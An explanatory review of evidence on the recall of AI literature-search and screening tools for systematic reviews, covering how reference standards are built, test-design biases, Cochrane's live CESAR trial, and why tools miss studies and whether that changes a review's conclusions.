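Searches often miss more studies than a pair of screeners does. In nine reviews of diagnostic tests, the reported MEDLINE and Embase searches found 256 of the 302 included articles, or 85% (*Improving search efficiency for systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy*). One review's searches missed 14 of 51 articles, although the databases contained all 14. *Optimizing literature search in systematic reviews* found that MEDLINE, Embase and CENTRAL (Cochrane's register of trials) together gave a median recall of 88.9% across 23 reviews of muscle and joint disorders.

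In both cases the missing articles were on the final lists, so the reviewers must have found them another way. The percentages therefore measure the share of each team's final list that the database search found. They leave out any study the team never found, so they probably overstate the searches' true recall.

A new search by a different method can find some of the studies that the original search missed. In Lau and Golder's test, for example, Elicit found eleven extra studies. The extra studies found by otto-SR are weaker evidence of search failures, since some may reflect screening errors or be newer trials.

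### An audit of 250 reference lists

The broadest challenge to human lists concerns the references in ordinary papers. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) took 250 computer science papers from June 2025, postdating the training data of every model they tested. They first measured how many of each paper's references a search could recover, then asked whether those references were a sound standard.

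In their search, a language model writes keyword queries about the paper, and the program sends these to three scholarly databases. It then adds the papers that the results cite, the papers those cite, and so on, up to three steps away or until it reaches a size limit. A re-ranker then sorts the pool by relevance to the original paper. The researchers tried one that compares the meaning of texts numerically (Qwen3), one in which a language model writes arguments for and against citing each candidate, and a combination of the two.

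Plain keyword search never exceeded about 15% recall, even with 100,000 results, while every version that followed bibliographies passed 80% within 10,000 results. Sahu and colleagues call this an order-of-magnitude gain, though the ratio depends on the length of the list. At 1,000 results, the best version reached 51.9% recall and plain search reached 1.9%, a 27-fold difference. Two existing search agents reached 27.8% and 31.0% at that length, but they received only the abstract.

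Few readers would get the full benefit of 80% recall. The human reference lists averaged about 37 papers, so a reader would have to pick out about 30 of them from 10,000 results. The best version found 22.2% of the listed papers in its first 100 results. Following bibliographies also reproduces other authors' citing habits, so it is well suited to recovering a human reference list whether or not every entry is relevant.

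To check relevance, the researchers had a different language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read the full citing paper and each cited paper's title and abstract, and grade the cited paper from 0 to 5. The model then graded the re-rankers' top results, cut to the same length as the authors' list.

| Source of the list | Graded 3 or higher | Mean score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 51.4% | 51.2 |
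| Qwen3 | 86.0% | 62.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 62.1% | 45.6 |
| Both combined | 87.8% | 62.4 |
| Plain keyword search | 2.3% | 17.3 |

A grade of 3 meant that the candidate covered significant aspects of the citing paper's field. Measured against the authors' lists, a search that returned every reference graded 3 or higher, and none of the others, would have a recall of about 51%. The re-rankers also found many papers that the judge graded as relevant but the authors had not cited. Only 16.8% of Qwen3's first 20 results were in the authors' lists, although the judge gave 86% of its results a passing grade.

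The result depends heavily on which grades count as relevant. Another 38.2% of the human references received a grade of 2, meaning the cited paper treated the subject as a secondary element. Counting grade 2 as relevant raises the human share to about 90% and the two best re-rankers' shares to 98–100%, which shrinks the gap from about 35 percentage points to 10 or less.

A citation can also be appropriate when the cited paper is on a different topic. The low-scoring references included Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, cited in a paper about adapting models to new tasks, and PyTorch, a programming library, cited in a paper about AI safety. Researchers should credit the methods and software they use, but the judge was instructed to rate how closely the two papers matched in topic, methods and aims, not why one cited the other. Sahu and colleagues accept that such citations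 are defensible, but think they should not make up nearly half of a reference list.

Favouritism explains little of the gap. About 5.1% of human citations were to papers that shared an author with the citing paper, compared with about 2% for the best re-rankers. These human self-citations scored slightly higher than the other human citations, so they did not pull the human average down.

No human checked the judge's grades either. The test favours Qwen3 because it ranks papers by similarity of meaning and the judge graded something close to that, whereas the human authors chose papers to support an argument. The audit is therefore good evidence that a reference list is a poor standard for topical search, and weaker evidence that authors choose their references badly. It has little bearing on systematic reviews, in which people check every included study against fixed criteria.

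### Scoring against a combined list

Evaluators of search engines faced the same problem long before language models. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) explains that people could judge every document in the first test collections, but that this is practical only for small collections. TREC, an American series of search evaluations, therefore adopted pooling, in which assessors judge the combined top results of the competing systems and all other documents count as irrelevant.

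The same method can score a tool and a review together. Suppose a review lists 50 studies, and a tool finds 45 of them plus 15 others that adjudicators accept as eligible. The combined list then has 65 studies.

| | Recall against the review's list | Recall against the combined list |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 45 / 50 = 90% | 60 / 65 = 92% |
| Reviewers | 50 / 50 = 100% | 50 / 65 = 77% |

When the 15 extra studies count as correct, the tool's recall barely changes, but it goes from 10 points below the reviewers' recall to 15 points above it. If the tool returned 80 papers in all, its precision also rises from 56% to 75%.

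The combined list still omits any study that both the tool and the reviewers missed. If another 20 eligible studies exist, the tool's true recall is 71% (60 out of 85), not 92%, and the reviewers' is 59%, not 77%. The tool stays ahead because both scores fall in the same proportion.

The comparison also favours the tool because it searched after the reviewers, and only its additions could enlarge the list. If a second team of people then found those 20 studies, human searches would have found 70 of 85, or 82%, compared with the tool's 71%, reversing the order. Lenient judgments of eligibility also help the tool. If 5 of its 15 extra studies were not eligible, the reviewers' recall on the corrected list of 60 would be 83% instead of 77%. In a fairer test, assessors would judge the tool's additions mixed with records from a new human search, without knowing where each record came from.

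Reusing an old pool causes the opposite problem. A new kind of search may find relevant documents that no earlier system retrieved, and it gets no credit for them unless someone judges them (*On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, 2020). *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 11 search systems on four collections. For each family of systems in turn, the study treated documents that only that family had found as irrelevant. This reversed 19 comparisons between pairs of systems, and judging the missing documents corrected all 19.

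Nelson and colleagues used a language model as the judge, which makes it affordable to assess every new document. The model counted more documents as relevant than the human assessors did, so measured recall fell by 17% to 39%. In a collection of COVID research, two models gave different judgments on 27% of the documents but ranked the search systems in nearly the same order. Model judges are therefore more useful for comparing tools than for estimating what share of the literature a tool has found.

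People can judge the papers in a pool by a standard that suits the task. In *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025), assessors imagined writing a paper's related-work section and decided from each abstract whether they would read the work to consider citing it. This standard is closer to what a user wants from a deep-research agent than a match with one author's bibliography.

### How much the gaps can explain

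Defenders of published reviews reply that a published review's list of studies is still the best standard available. Review teams check it in several stages, and later stages can correct earlier mistakes. In the orthopaedic review, for example, checking reference lists recovered 11 publications that had been missed earlier. The percentages for a single screener or a single database search therefore understate what a careful team eventually finds.

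Gaps in a human review also cannot account for a tool's failure to find the studies that the review lists. If a tool finds 15 of a review's 50 studies, its recall is 30%. To reach 80% on a combined list of both sets of studies, it would need to find 125 more eligible studies that the reviewers had missed, since (15 + 125) / (50 + 125) = 80%. The reviewers' own recall would then be only 29%. Nothing in the tests of Elicit suggests that reviewers missed so many studies. Even when Lau and Golder counted the eleven extra studies that Elicit found, its recall was only 39%.

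Surveys are a less reliable standard, because their authors choose which papers to cite. But the reference lists in Zhang and colleagues' re-test consist of papers that annotators could place in each survey's own map of its field, so they probably include few passing citations to software or training methods. The best agent found about 25% of those papers. Even if half of the papers it missed were unnecessary, excluding them would raise its recall to only about 40%.

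The listed papers are not especially hard to find. In *SurGE* (2025), another test based on surveys, an ordinary semantic search retrieved 68% of the surveys' references within its first 1,000 results, but systems that searched for papers and wrote a survey cited fewer than 10% of them.

Errors in the standard matter much more when a tool's recall is high. If one screener keeps 96 of 100 listed studies and another keeps 98, two wrongly listed studies could account for the difference, so choosing between the screeners requires checking the disputed records. But a tool that finds only 20% to 40% of the listed studies has missed far more than errors in the list can explain.

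## Whether results on finished reviews hold for new ones

Nearly all tests so far use finished reviews. Researchers give a tool the old question or the old search results, then compare its choices with the list people already settled on. A team starting a new review has no such list, so it has to assume that recall measured on other reviews will hold for its own. This assumption may be too optimistic if the model learned the answers in training, or if the researchers adjusted the prompt to the test review, used a sample rich in relevant records, or picked a review that was easy to work with.

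### How a replay can raise the score

Language models learn from huge collections of web text, which may include the published review and its list of studies. A model could then keep a study because it has memorised the list, even if the abstract alone would not have led it to do so. This can't happen with a new review, because its list doesn't exist yet. Whether the training text included the study itself matters less, since it will also include many of the older studies relevant to a new review.

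Researchers can rule out this kind of contamination by testing models on reviews that appeared after their training ended. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (Adam, Abosabie and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on four reviews from July to December 2024. The models, Mistral Large and two versions of Llama 3, had training cut-offs between March 2023 and June 2024. Their mean recall was 83.6%, well below the 95% that reviewers commonly want. This doesn't show how much contamination raises other scores, because the models were older and many of the prompts left out the review's criteria. To measure that directly, researchers would have to run the same model and prompt on similar reviews from before and after the cut-off.

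Prompt tuning is harder to rule out. Researchers often try a prompt, look at its mistakes, rewrite it and report how the last version does on the same records, so part of the improvement is luck. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts, each with a true recall of 85%, on a review with 20 relevant studies. If the prompts' errors were independent, there would be a 55% chance that at least one prompt found all 20. Real prompts share many errors, so the effect is smaller, but the team is still reporting the best of several scores.

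The remedy is to develop the prompt on one set of records, then test it once, unchanged, on another. Recall can still be high under these conditions. Adam and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cao and colleagues that kept development and test data separate, using 48,425 citations from ten reviews. In that study, a version of GPT-4 had a mean recall of 97.7% and a specificity of 85.2%.

A sample with too high a proportion of relevant records inflates precision, as in the 800-record Cochrane sample. It doesn't change recall directly, but it makes a lenient prompt look practical. In the smallest review that Adam and colleagues used, 23 of 66 records were relevant, and the average specificity of 43.8% left about 24 irrelevant records to read. In the earlier set of 10,000 records, the same specificity would leave about 5,600 to read. A team with that much to read would probably make the prompt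 stricter and lose some recall.

Researchers can avoid this by screening the whole search result or a random sample of it, but a random sample may contain very few relevant records. *Validating Large Language Models for Title-Abstract Screening in Low-Prevalence Systematic Reviews* (2026) used 500 random records from a review of urban green space and mental health. Human screeners had kept only 8 of them, so each one a model missed lowered its recall by 12.5 percentage points.

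| Model | Relevant records kept | Recall (95% confidence interval) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8 of 8 | 100% (68–100%) | 85.8% |
| Mistral Large | 8 of 8 | 100% (68–100%) | 69.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7 of 8 | 87.5% (53–98%) | 87.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 of 8 | 87.5% (53–98%) | 87.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3 of 8 | 37.5% (14–69%) | 98.0% |

The test shows that DeepSeek was too strict, but it doesn't show how the other four rank. GPT-4.1's only miss was a study of Dhaka that the human screeners had been unsure about and later excluded. Relevant records are so rare here that a sample would need about 4,500 records to contain the 72 relevant ones required to establish 95% recall. The researchers also revised their prompt after looking at its output on the same 500 records, which they acknowledge may have raised the scores slightly.

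Researchers also choose reviews for convenience, often using their own or one with complete data and clear criteria. Adam and colleagues required each review to appear in a highly ranked journal, give full details of its PubMed search, and include between 10 and 50 studies, all in English. Many other researchers use Cochrane reviews, which made up only 3.5% of the reviews published between 2013 and 2022, according to a figure cited in *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (Godhwani and Benrimoh, 2025). A fairer test would draw reviews at random, or take every recent one in order, and report the recall for each.

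### The same models on two reviews

Godhwani and Benrimoh tested models on two non-Cochrane psychiatric reviews. One covered research on tracking mental health with phones and wearable devices, and included 63 of 821 records. The other was about how many patients have early warning symptoms before psychosis, and included 71 of 7,741. Their open-source program, OLIVER, prompted each model with the review's criteria and an instruction to keep a record only if it met all of them.

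| Model | Recall, phones and wearables | Recall, psychosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.4% | 46.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 85.7% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5 | 90.5% | 52.1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 92.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemini Flash | 98.4% | 21.1% |

A team that had seen only the first column might have trusted Gemini Flash, which then missed almost four-fifths of the psychosis studies. Memorised answers can't explain the pattern, because they would have helped only with the psychosis review, the only one of the two already published. The strict instruction is a more likely cause, because an abstract may not report how many patients had early symptoms even if the article does. All five models also had higher specificity on the psychosis review, so they were rejecting more records of every kind.

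When the models did badly on the psychosis review, the researchers reorganised its criteria and changed the prompt to favour inclusion. Grok's recall rose from 43.7% to 84.5%, and its specificity fell from 97.9% to 74.9%. Tuning can achieve a lot, but the researchers changed the prompt because they had scores showing that the original was failing, and a team working on a new review would not have those scores.

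GPT-5-mini's results are less certain. Alone, it kept all 63 studies in one review and 57 of 71 in the other. But Godhwani and Benrimoh also report that GPT-5-mini and Grok together kept only 39 of the 71, even though the pair kept any record that either model selected. The pair can't keep fewer studies than GPT-5-mini alone under that rule, so either separate runs differed widely or one of the figures is wrong.

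In OLIVER, single models' confidence scores were almost useless for helping a team without an answer key choose which rejections to re-read. Using the scores this way requires good calibration, which means that decisions made with 90% confidence are correct about 90% of the time. OLIVER asked for a score between 0 and 1 with every decision. Judged against the final lists, the average gap between confidence and actual results ranged from 0.38 to 0.79 for single models.

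Pairing Grok with GPT-5-nano and averaging their confidence reduced the gap to between 0.14 and 0.19 on the psychosis review, but the pair still found only 31% to 44% of the studies, depending on how the researchers combined the decisions. Calibration, like accuracy, can look good because almost every record is irrelevant. A program that rejected all 7,741 records with 99% confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated.

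### Variation between prompts and topics

Adam and colleagues wrote 515 prompts and ran each with three models on four reviews, once with titles and once with abstracts, for 12,360 runs in total. The standard deviation of recall across runs was 17.0 percentage points. Part of this spread arose because the reviews had only 10 to 23 relevant studies, so one decision could change recall by 4 to 10 points.

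Average recall was similar for the four reviews, between 82.5% and 86.4%. The prompts differed far more, with averages from 35.6% to 98.8%. The prompt with the highest recall contained no screening instructions apart from the format of the answer. It read, "You are a world-class clinical researcher." With so little to go on, the models kept nearly everything, and specificity was 8.7%. Telling them more about the review made them reject more records of both kinds:

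| What the prompt included | Mean recall | Mean specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the review | 84.5% | 27.6% |
| That the screening was for a meta-analysis or systematic review | 87.1% | 26.9% |
| The review's title | 82.9% | 45.9% |
| Its inclusion and exclusion criteria | 79.9% | 52.9% |

The researchers estimated the effect of this trade-off on an average 67-week review, assuming screening takes a fifth of the work. The prompt with the best balance of recall and precision would save 8.4 to 8.8 weeks but lose 28% of the relevant studies. The prompt with the highest recall would lose about 1% and save just over a week. Adam and colleagues suggest short, general prompts for early screening, but that advice is hard to justify if it saves only about a week. Looareesuwan and colleagues got much better results with a newer model by giving it the criteria and telling it to keep doubtful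 records.

Recall can also depend on the kind of question. In *ACCURACY OF CLOUD-BASED LARGE LANGUAGE MODELS TO SCREEN ABSTRACTS*, presented in November 2026, Martin, Witkowski and colleagues tested GPT-5-nano on five targeted reviews, which are narrower and less exhaustive than systematic ones. The model scored each abstract five times, from 1 (definitely exclude) to 5 (definitely include), and the researchers kept every abstract with an average score above 1. Recall ranged from 90% for a review of the burden of rare infections to 98% for one on how well cancer treatments work in ordinary practice.

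In the rare-infections review, the model gave a tenth of the relevant abstracts the lowest score, 1, all five times, so repeating the run did not expose those errors. For treatment reviews in liver disease and cancer, the researchers found cut-offs that kept recall at 95% or more and reduced human screening by 40% to 43%. They found no safe cut-off for broader reviews of disease burden or a product's value.

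Even these figures may overstate the model's performance. The researchers, who all work for the review company Crystallise, refined the questions and criteria for the model and chose the cut-offs after seeing the results. They also changed between 0.4% and 22.1% of the human decisions after re-reading papers with extreme AI scores. If those changes went into the reference standard, the model was tested partly against decisions that its own scores had influenced.

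### Ranking every study in 25 Cochrane reviews

An average can hide a few studies that a tool ranks very low, so Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, looked at the worst-ranked study instead. They took the 25 most recent Cochrane reviews with at least five included studies, as of May 2025, and repeated the reviews' database searches. GPT-5 received each review's criteria and one example of an included study, then ranked the abstracts by how likely they were to qualify. The researchers would have called GPT-5 highly useful if every included study had ranked in the top 500 or the top 15%.

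It failed on both main reports and supplementary ones, such as protocols and subgroup analyses. The top 15% contained 425 of 535 main reports (79.4%) and 383 of 588 supplementary reports (65.1%). The 110 missed main reports matter more, because a trial with a missed supplementary report may still be found through its main report. People would have had to read 89% of the 144,120 abstracts to find every main report and 96% to find every supplementary report.

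Sung and colleagues also ran ASReview on the ten most recent reviews, telling it after each suggestion whether the review had included that study. Its first 500 suggestions per review contained 373 of the 419 included reports (89%). They stopped there, so we can't tell how many more suggestions it would have needed to find the other 46.

These reviews came out months before the August 2025 version of GPT-5, so the model is unlikely to have memorised many of their lists of included studies. The selection is also better than a convenience sample. But the researchers refined the ranking prompt over several attempts. They also do not report results for each review, so GPT-5 may have ranked every included study high enough in many of the 25. According to the paper's subtitle, people still need to review all abstracts. A test of one ranking prompt cannot support a conclusion that broad, but it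 does show that reading only the top of GPT-5's ranking would have been unsafe.

### How carefully researchers run these tests

In most of the 19 studies that Clark and colleagues assessed, the choice of reviews contributed to the risk of bias, usually because the study used a single review or a convenience sample. The team also doubted that many of the results would apply elsewhere, because the samples were small or covered few topics.

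Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues published a much larger assessment, *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* in June 2026. They searched nine databases up to December 2025 and found 229 studies, which tested language models on 440 review tasks, including screening and data extraction. Researchers in these studies reported a basic precaution, locking the test set before they optimised the prompt, for only one of the 440 tasks.

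A team may have taken a precaution without reporting it, and some studies may not have tuned their prompts at all. Lai and colleagues rated 60.6% of their assessments as having a low risk of bias, a more favorable result than Clark's. But reports often left out details that readers would need to check the work. On a scale from 0 to 1, reporting scores averaged 0.12 for protocol information and 0.30 for model details.

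Researchers claimed that the model outperformed a comparator in 64.8% of tasks and was ready for practical use in 47.5%, though nearly always with qualifications. Christian Cao, who led the work on otto-SR, is one of Lai's co-authors, so the criticism comes partly from within the field.

### Cochrane's test on live updates

Testing a tool during a live review avoids several of these problems. Nobody has yet decided which new records qualify, so the model can't have memorised the decisions and researchers can't adjust the prompt to match them. The records also come from a real search and include the many irrelevant results that such a search usually returns.

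Cochrane is running such a test, called CESAR, on 10 to 15 updates of its own reviews. Gartlehner, who leads it, borrowed the design from adaptive platform trials, which compare several treatments with a shared control group and can add or drop treatments during the trial. Cochrane received 48 proposals, shortlisted nine tools and chose two, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge. Gartlehner writes in *What makes Cochrane’s new AI study innovative?* that five more tools are in reserve.

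Under the protocol that Gartlehner and colleagues published in August 2026, the researchers assign the tools to reviews by block randomisation, which keeps the groups balanced. They test each tool on abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction, both with human help and fully automated. The control is Cochrane's usual method, in which two trained researchers work independently.

The outcomes include recall, precision, working time and ease of use. The researchers will also repeat the fully automated tasks ten times in one day to see whether recall stays the same, and check whether errors change a meta-analysis or the reviewers' certainty in the evidence. They plan to drop a screening tool if its recall is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. These limits are lenient when there are few relevant studies. A tool that kept 45 of 50 relevant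 studies would not be dropped, because the upper end of its interval is about 97%.

CESAR's analysis is exploratory and uses a convenience sample of review updates. It did not test searching, so the results cannot show whether AI tools can replace an expert search. Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of his employers, has owned a stake in Nested Knowledge since 2024. He reports no personal interest in either tool.

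Cochrane (2026) said in September that it expected findings later in the year. In October, *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) still explained why reviewers needed the study. Cochrane does not appear to have published interim or final results by early December.

### Old figures and newer models

Developers can object that newer models are available by the time these tests are published. Gartlehner accepts the point, and designed CESAR to admit new tools partly for that reason. The delays are long. Adam and colleagues published results in April 2026 for a Mistral model from July 2024, and the study with 8 relevant records was run in August 2025 but published in May 2026.

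A low score for an old model is therefore weak evidence against a current one. High scores may not carry over either, since a new version may respond differently to a prompt written for its predecessor. Newer models are not reliably better at screening. On the review of phones and wearables, GPT-5 was 19 percentage points ahead of the older GPT-4o-mini, but on the psychosis review it was only 6 points ahead and still missed almost half of the studies. Huotala and colleagues also found little improvement from newer models in their software engineering tests.

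A new model may have memorised the answers to an old test. The four reviews from 2024 were a fair test for Llama 3, but a 2026 model may have been trained on all of them. Developers who want to show that a new version is better therefore need to test it on recent reviews as well as the old ones.

A published recall figure applies to one version of a model, with one prompt, on one kind of review. If any of these changes, the figure can still help a team decide which tools to try, but the team should test the chosen tool on a sample of its own records before letting it reject records that nobody has read. Some patterns are more likely to hold than any single score. Stricter prompts have tended to lower recall in both older and newer models, and good results on one review have repeatedly failed to carry over to another.

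## Which sources are missed, why, and whether they change the conclusion

A tool can miss a study because its database doesn't contain it, because the search ranks it too low, or because the screener rejects it. The remedy depends on the cause, since searching another database won't recover a study that the screener would reject. Elicit missed 125 articles from Lau and Golder's four reviews, and they recorded what happened to each one.

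| Review | Missed | Not in Semantic Scholar | In Semantic Scholar but not retrieved | Retrieved but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping | 42 | 5 | 26 | 11 |
| Physical activity | 38 | 5 | 22 | 11 |
| Fertility treatment | 16 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Breast reconstruction | 29 | 0 | 21 | 8 |
| All four | 125 | 15 | 76 | 34 |

Ranking caused most of the misses. About 61% of the missed articles were in Semantic Scholar, the database that Elicit searches, but not among the 500 papers Elicit returned. Another 27% were lost in screening, and 12% were not in the database.

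### Sources the tool cannot reach

According to Booth in *A Discussion of Agentic Tools for Literature Identification*, Undermind and Consensus also rely heavily on Semantic Scholar, although Consensus adds OpenAlex, another large index. Someone who puts the same question to Elicit, Undermind and Consensus is therefore mostly searching the same database three times. If all three return the same papers, that is weak evidence that the list is complete, because a gap in Semantic Scholar can affect all of them.

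Booth asks what the extra searches add but doesn't measure it. Extra searches could still help with ranking, since 76 of the 91 articles Elicit missed were in the shared database, and another tool might have placed some of them higher. Finding the other 15 would have required a different source.

Relying on PubMed alone can leave larger gaps. *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* matched only 1,175 (72%) of the 1,640 publications included in 32 Cochrane reviews to PubMed records. The matching software may have missed some publications that are in PubMed, but Cochrane's lists also include conference papers and research reports, which a journal index may not contain.

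Such reports are grey literature, meaning material published outside academic journals and books. The librarian Tay notes in *AI Academic Search and the Missing Middle of Literature Discovery* that Undermind's index covers only articles, so Claude can sometimes do better by finding grey literature. Booth warns that AI search tools overlook the World Health Organization's document archive. The problem is less general for trial registries, where researchers record trials and sometimes post results, since Booth lists Elicit as covering about 500,000 clinical trials. Neither writer measured how many eligible reports or registry entries the tools miss.

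Paywalls explain few of Elicit's retrieval failures. Elicit chose its 500 papers by title and abstract, which are usually free to read. Of the 76 articles it failed to retrieve from Semantic Scholar, 51 were open access, including all 22 of the missed articles on physical activity. Lau and Golder don't report how many of the articles Elicit found were open access, so we can't tell from their figures whether it is more likely to find open-access papers.

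Paywalls matter more once a tool needs the full text. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes an automated system for meta-analysis that included five of the seven studies in a human benchmark. Its search missed one of the other two, and it couldn't obtain the PDF of the other. In *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, Elicit lacked the full text for 10 of 20 candidate papers. A reviewer obtained the six that looked relevant, but none met all the criteria for direct evidence, so Elicit's lack of access didn't cause this review to miss any.

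People also can't always get the full text. Looareesuwan and colleagues set aside 545 of 11,389 records for this reason. The share ranged across reviews from under 1% for hernia surgery to 24% for the cost-effectiveness of heart failure drugs.

### Sources below the cut-off

A semantic search returns only its top-ranked results, so the length of that list limits recall. Booth found that the free version of Consensus never included more than 50 studies. On a topic with 200 relevant papers, it could therefore find at most a quarter of them.

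The World Bank's *The evidence AI leaves behind*, published in November 2026, measured how much the method and depth of a search matter. The bank's researchers tested ImpactAI, its tool for finding randomised trials of development programmes, on 29 systematic reviews. They counted only trials among the 7,354 then in ImpactAI's database, so gaps in coverage could not lower the scores.

In the first method, a language model translated the question into catalogue labels, and the system returned every trial with those labels. This method handles synonyms well, since "cash transfer" and "unconditional grant" can share a label, but it fails when the catalogue has no suitable label. One user asked what helps households recover after natural disasters. The catalogue had a label for drought but none for disasters in general, so the search could miss trials about floods and earthquakes.

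The second method ranked intervention-outcome pairs, such as cash transfers and school attendance, by how close they were in meaning to the question. A language model then read the closest pairs and discarded the irrelevant ones.

| Search method | Average recall | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue labels | 45% | 6 seconds |
| Semantic, closest 1,000 pairs | about 83% | – |
| Semantic, closest 2,500 pairs | 85% | 77 seconds |
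| Labels and semantic (2,500 pairs) combined | 88% | – |

Screening another 1,500 pairs raised recall by only about 2 percentage points. The missing 15% of trials therefore probably includes some that the language model screened and rejected and others ranked far below the cut-off. Adding the label search recovered about a fifth of the missing trials.

The results are good for semantic search, but they don't show that it can replace an expert. The 45% came from automatic labelling, not from a librarian's query, and Klerings cites a median recall of 88% for queries written by people. ImpactAI also searches a small collection of a single kind of study, whereas Elicit selected its 500 papers from more than 126 million, so far more irrelevant papers could displace relevant ones.

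### Relevant records that a screener rejects

A model that screens abstracts has little information about a record that doesn't have one. In *Using GPT‐4 for Title and Abstract Screening in a Literature Review*, about 5% of 45,855 records lacked an abstract, a title or keywords. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of software that analyses students' ratings of teaching, 602 of 1,484 records (41%) had no abstract, and the reviewers handled them separately.

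Some tests, including the one by Sanghera and colleagues, exclude records without abstracts, which can make recall look higher than it would be in use. If 10% of the relevant studies have no abstract and a tool misses all of them, 97% recall on the other studies is 87% overall.

More often, the abstract exists but omits a fact that the screener needs. Lau and Golder give reasons for 29 of Elicit's 34 wrong rejections, and 18 of these were for missing or uncertain information rather than a criterion that the study clearly failed. Elicit rejected four physical activity papers because it could not confirm that they concerned the UK, and three because it could not confirm the publication year, which is normally part of the record. A rule to keep doubtful papers would probably have prevented most of the 18 rejections.

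Studies that report side effects and other secondary outcomes are easy to miss in this way. *LitAutoScreener* reports that a DeepSeek model wrongly rejected some trials of vaccines against RSV, a respiratory virus. The human reviewers had decided not to exclude trials whose abstracts lacked safety results, because the full articles may include them. A review of harms is therefore likely to miss more studies at this stage than a review of the same treatment's main benefit.

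Looareesuwan and colleagues found that each of their three models tended to make different mistakes:

- Gemini 2.0 Flash had trouble when a study described its patients indirectly. It failed to recognise that people over 70 were a valid subset of "adults", or that patients taking osteoporosis drugs probably had osteoporosis.
- Llama 3.1 overlooked comparison groups that a paper called only "standard care". It also failed to recognise some emulated trials, which use existing patient data to imitate a randomised trial.
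- Qwen 2.5 sometimes required a study to meet every item on a list when any one of them would have been enough.

The researchers don't report how often each mistake occurred, but they show that reading the full text doesn't always help. In a review of emulated trials of statins, Gemini kept all 30 eligible studies when it screened their abstracts. It then rejected three to five of them after reading the articles, depending on the run. Under the full-text prompt, it had to reject a study if any criterion was missing or unclear, whereas under the abstract prompt it had to keep such studies.

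In *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, the human reviewers had disagreed on only 2 of the 12 abstracts the tool wrongly rejected, so ambiguous criteria explained little of the loss.

### Prestige, age and language

Recall counts all missed studies equally, but a tool may consistently favour one kind of paper. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models prefer prestigious work. The researchers gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 250 computer science questions with ten papers each, and asked for the best paper for each question. They then swapped the author names, venues and citation counts between high- and low-prestige papers, leaving every title and abstract unchanged.

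The recommendation changed in 39% of cases. When the researchers gave inflated credentials to papers of middling prestige, the recommendation changed in 22%. Random variation between runs may explain some of these changes, but would not explain why they tended to favour the paper with the better credentials. In a pilot with three small models, the publication venue had the most influence and the authors' institutions had almost none. Telling models to ignore prestige only partly solved the problem, and a mild version of the instruction made three leading models change their choice more often.

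Choosing one paper from ten is very different from trying to find them all, so the 39% does not estimate lost recall. Credentials cannot bias a screener that sees only titles and abstracts. The bias is more likely to matter when a deep-research agent picks a few sources from a long list of results.

There is less evidence for other alleged biases. Booth suggests that tools which use citation data may favour older papers because these have had more time to collect citations, and that tools rely too much on open-access and well-indexed work. Both are plausible, but he offers no measurements. Lau and Golder leave it to future research to determine whether Elicit favours certain types of study.

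Clark and colleagues describe one test of full-text screening that used separate sets of English articles, articles in other languages and grey literature. Combined error rates ranged from 4% to 46%, but these rates don't show how many relevant papers the model lost. In the five reviews by Looareesuwan and colleagues, only three eligible papers were not in English. Gemini and Llama kept all three when they read the full texts, and Qwen kept one. Three papers are far too few to establish whether these models are biased towards English.

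### How often missing studies change the result

*Outcome-based Evaluation* tested how missing publications affect a review's results. The researchers randomly removed publications from 32 Cochrane reviews and recalculated 824 results, such as the effect of a drug on one symptom. They repeated this 20 times and averaged the counts.

| Publications removed from each review | Average recall | Results that changed | Of these, impossible to calculate |
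|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 38 (5%) | 7 |
| 5 | 63% | 200 (24%) | 80 |
| 10 | 45% | 328 (40%) | 148 |

Even a tiny numerical difference counted as a change, and few results reversed direction. With five publications missing, 88 results no longer had the same sign, but the researchers could no longer calculate about 80 of these, which leaves about 8 real reversals, or 1% of the total. Losing a result altogether was more common than reversing it, because about half of the original results came from only one or two studies.

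The paper also describes how Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues repeated the searches for 60 Cochrane reviews using 14 shorter methods. They recalculated the main results and asked the original authors whether their conclusions would change. Searching one database plus either a second database or reference lists led to the opposite conclusion in 2% of cases (confidence interval 0% to 9%).

*Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution* found that human researchers had missed an average of at least 10% of the studies they should have included, and had left out 16% of the relevant results from the studies they did include. Both kinds of error can affect a conclusion, which is one reason otto-SR's changes to three Cochrane results can't be credited to better recall alone.

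### Why random losses do less harm

Removing publications at random is a mild test, because random losses don't tend to favour one answer. Suppose 100 trials of equal size have tested a treatment. In 80 of them, patients improve by 10 points on a symptom scale, and in the other 20 they don't improve. The average improvement is 8 points. A search that misses 5 trials at random will typically miss 4 positive trials and 1 null trial, leaving the average at 760 / 95 = 8 points. If a search misses 5 null trials instead, the average rises to 800 / 95 = 8.4 points.

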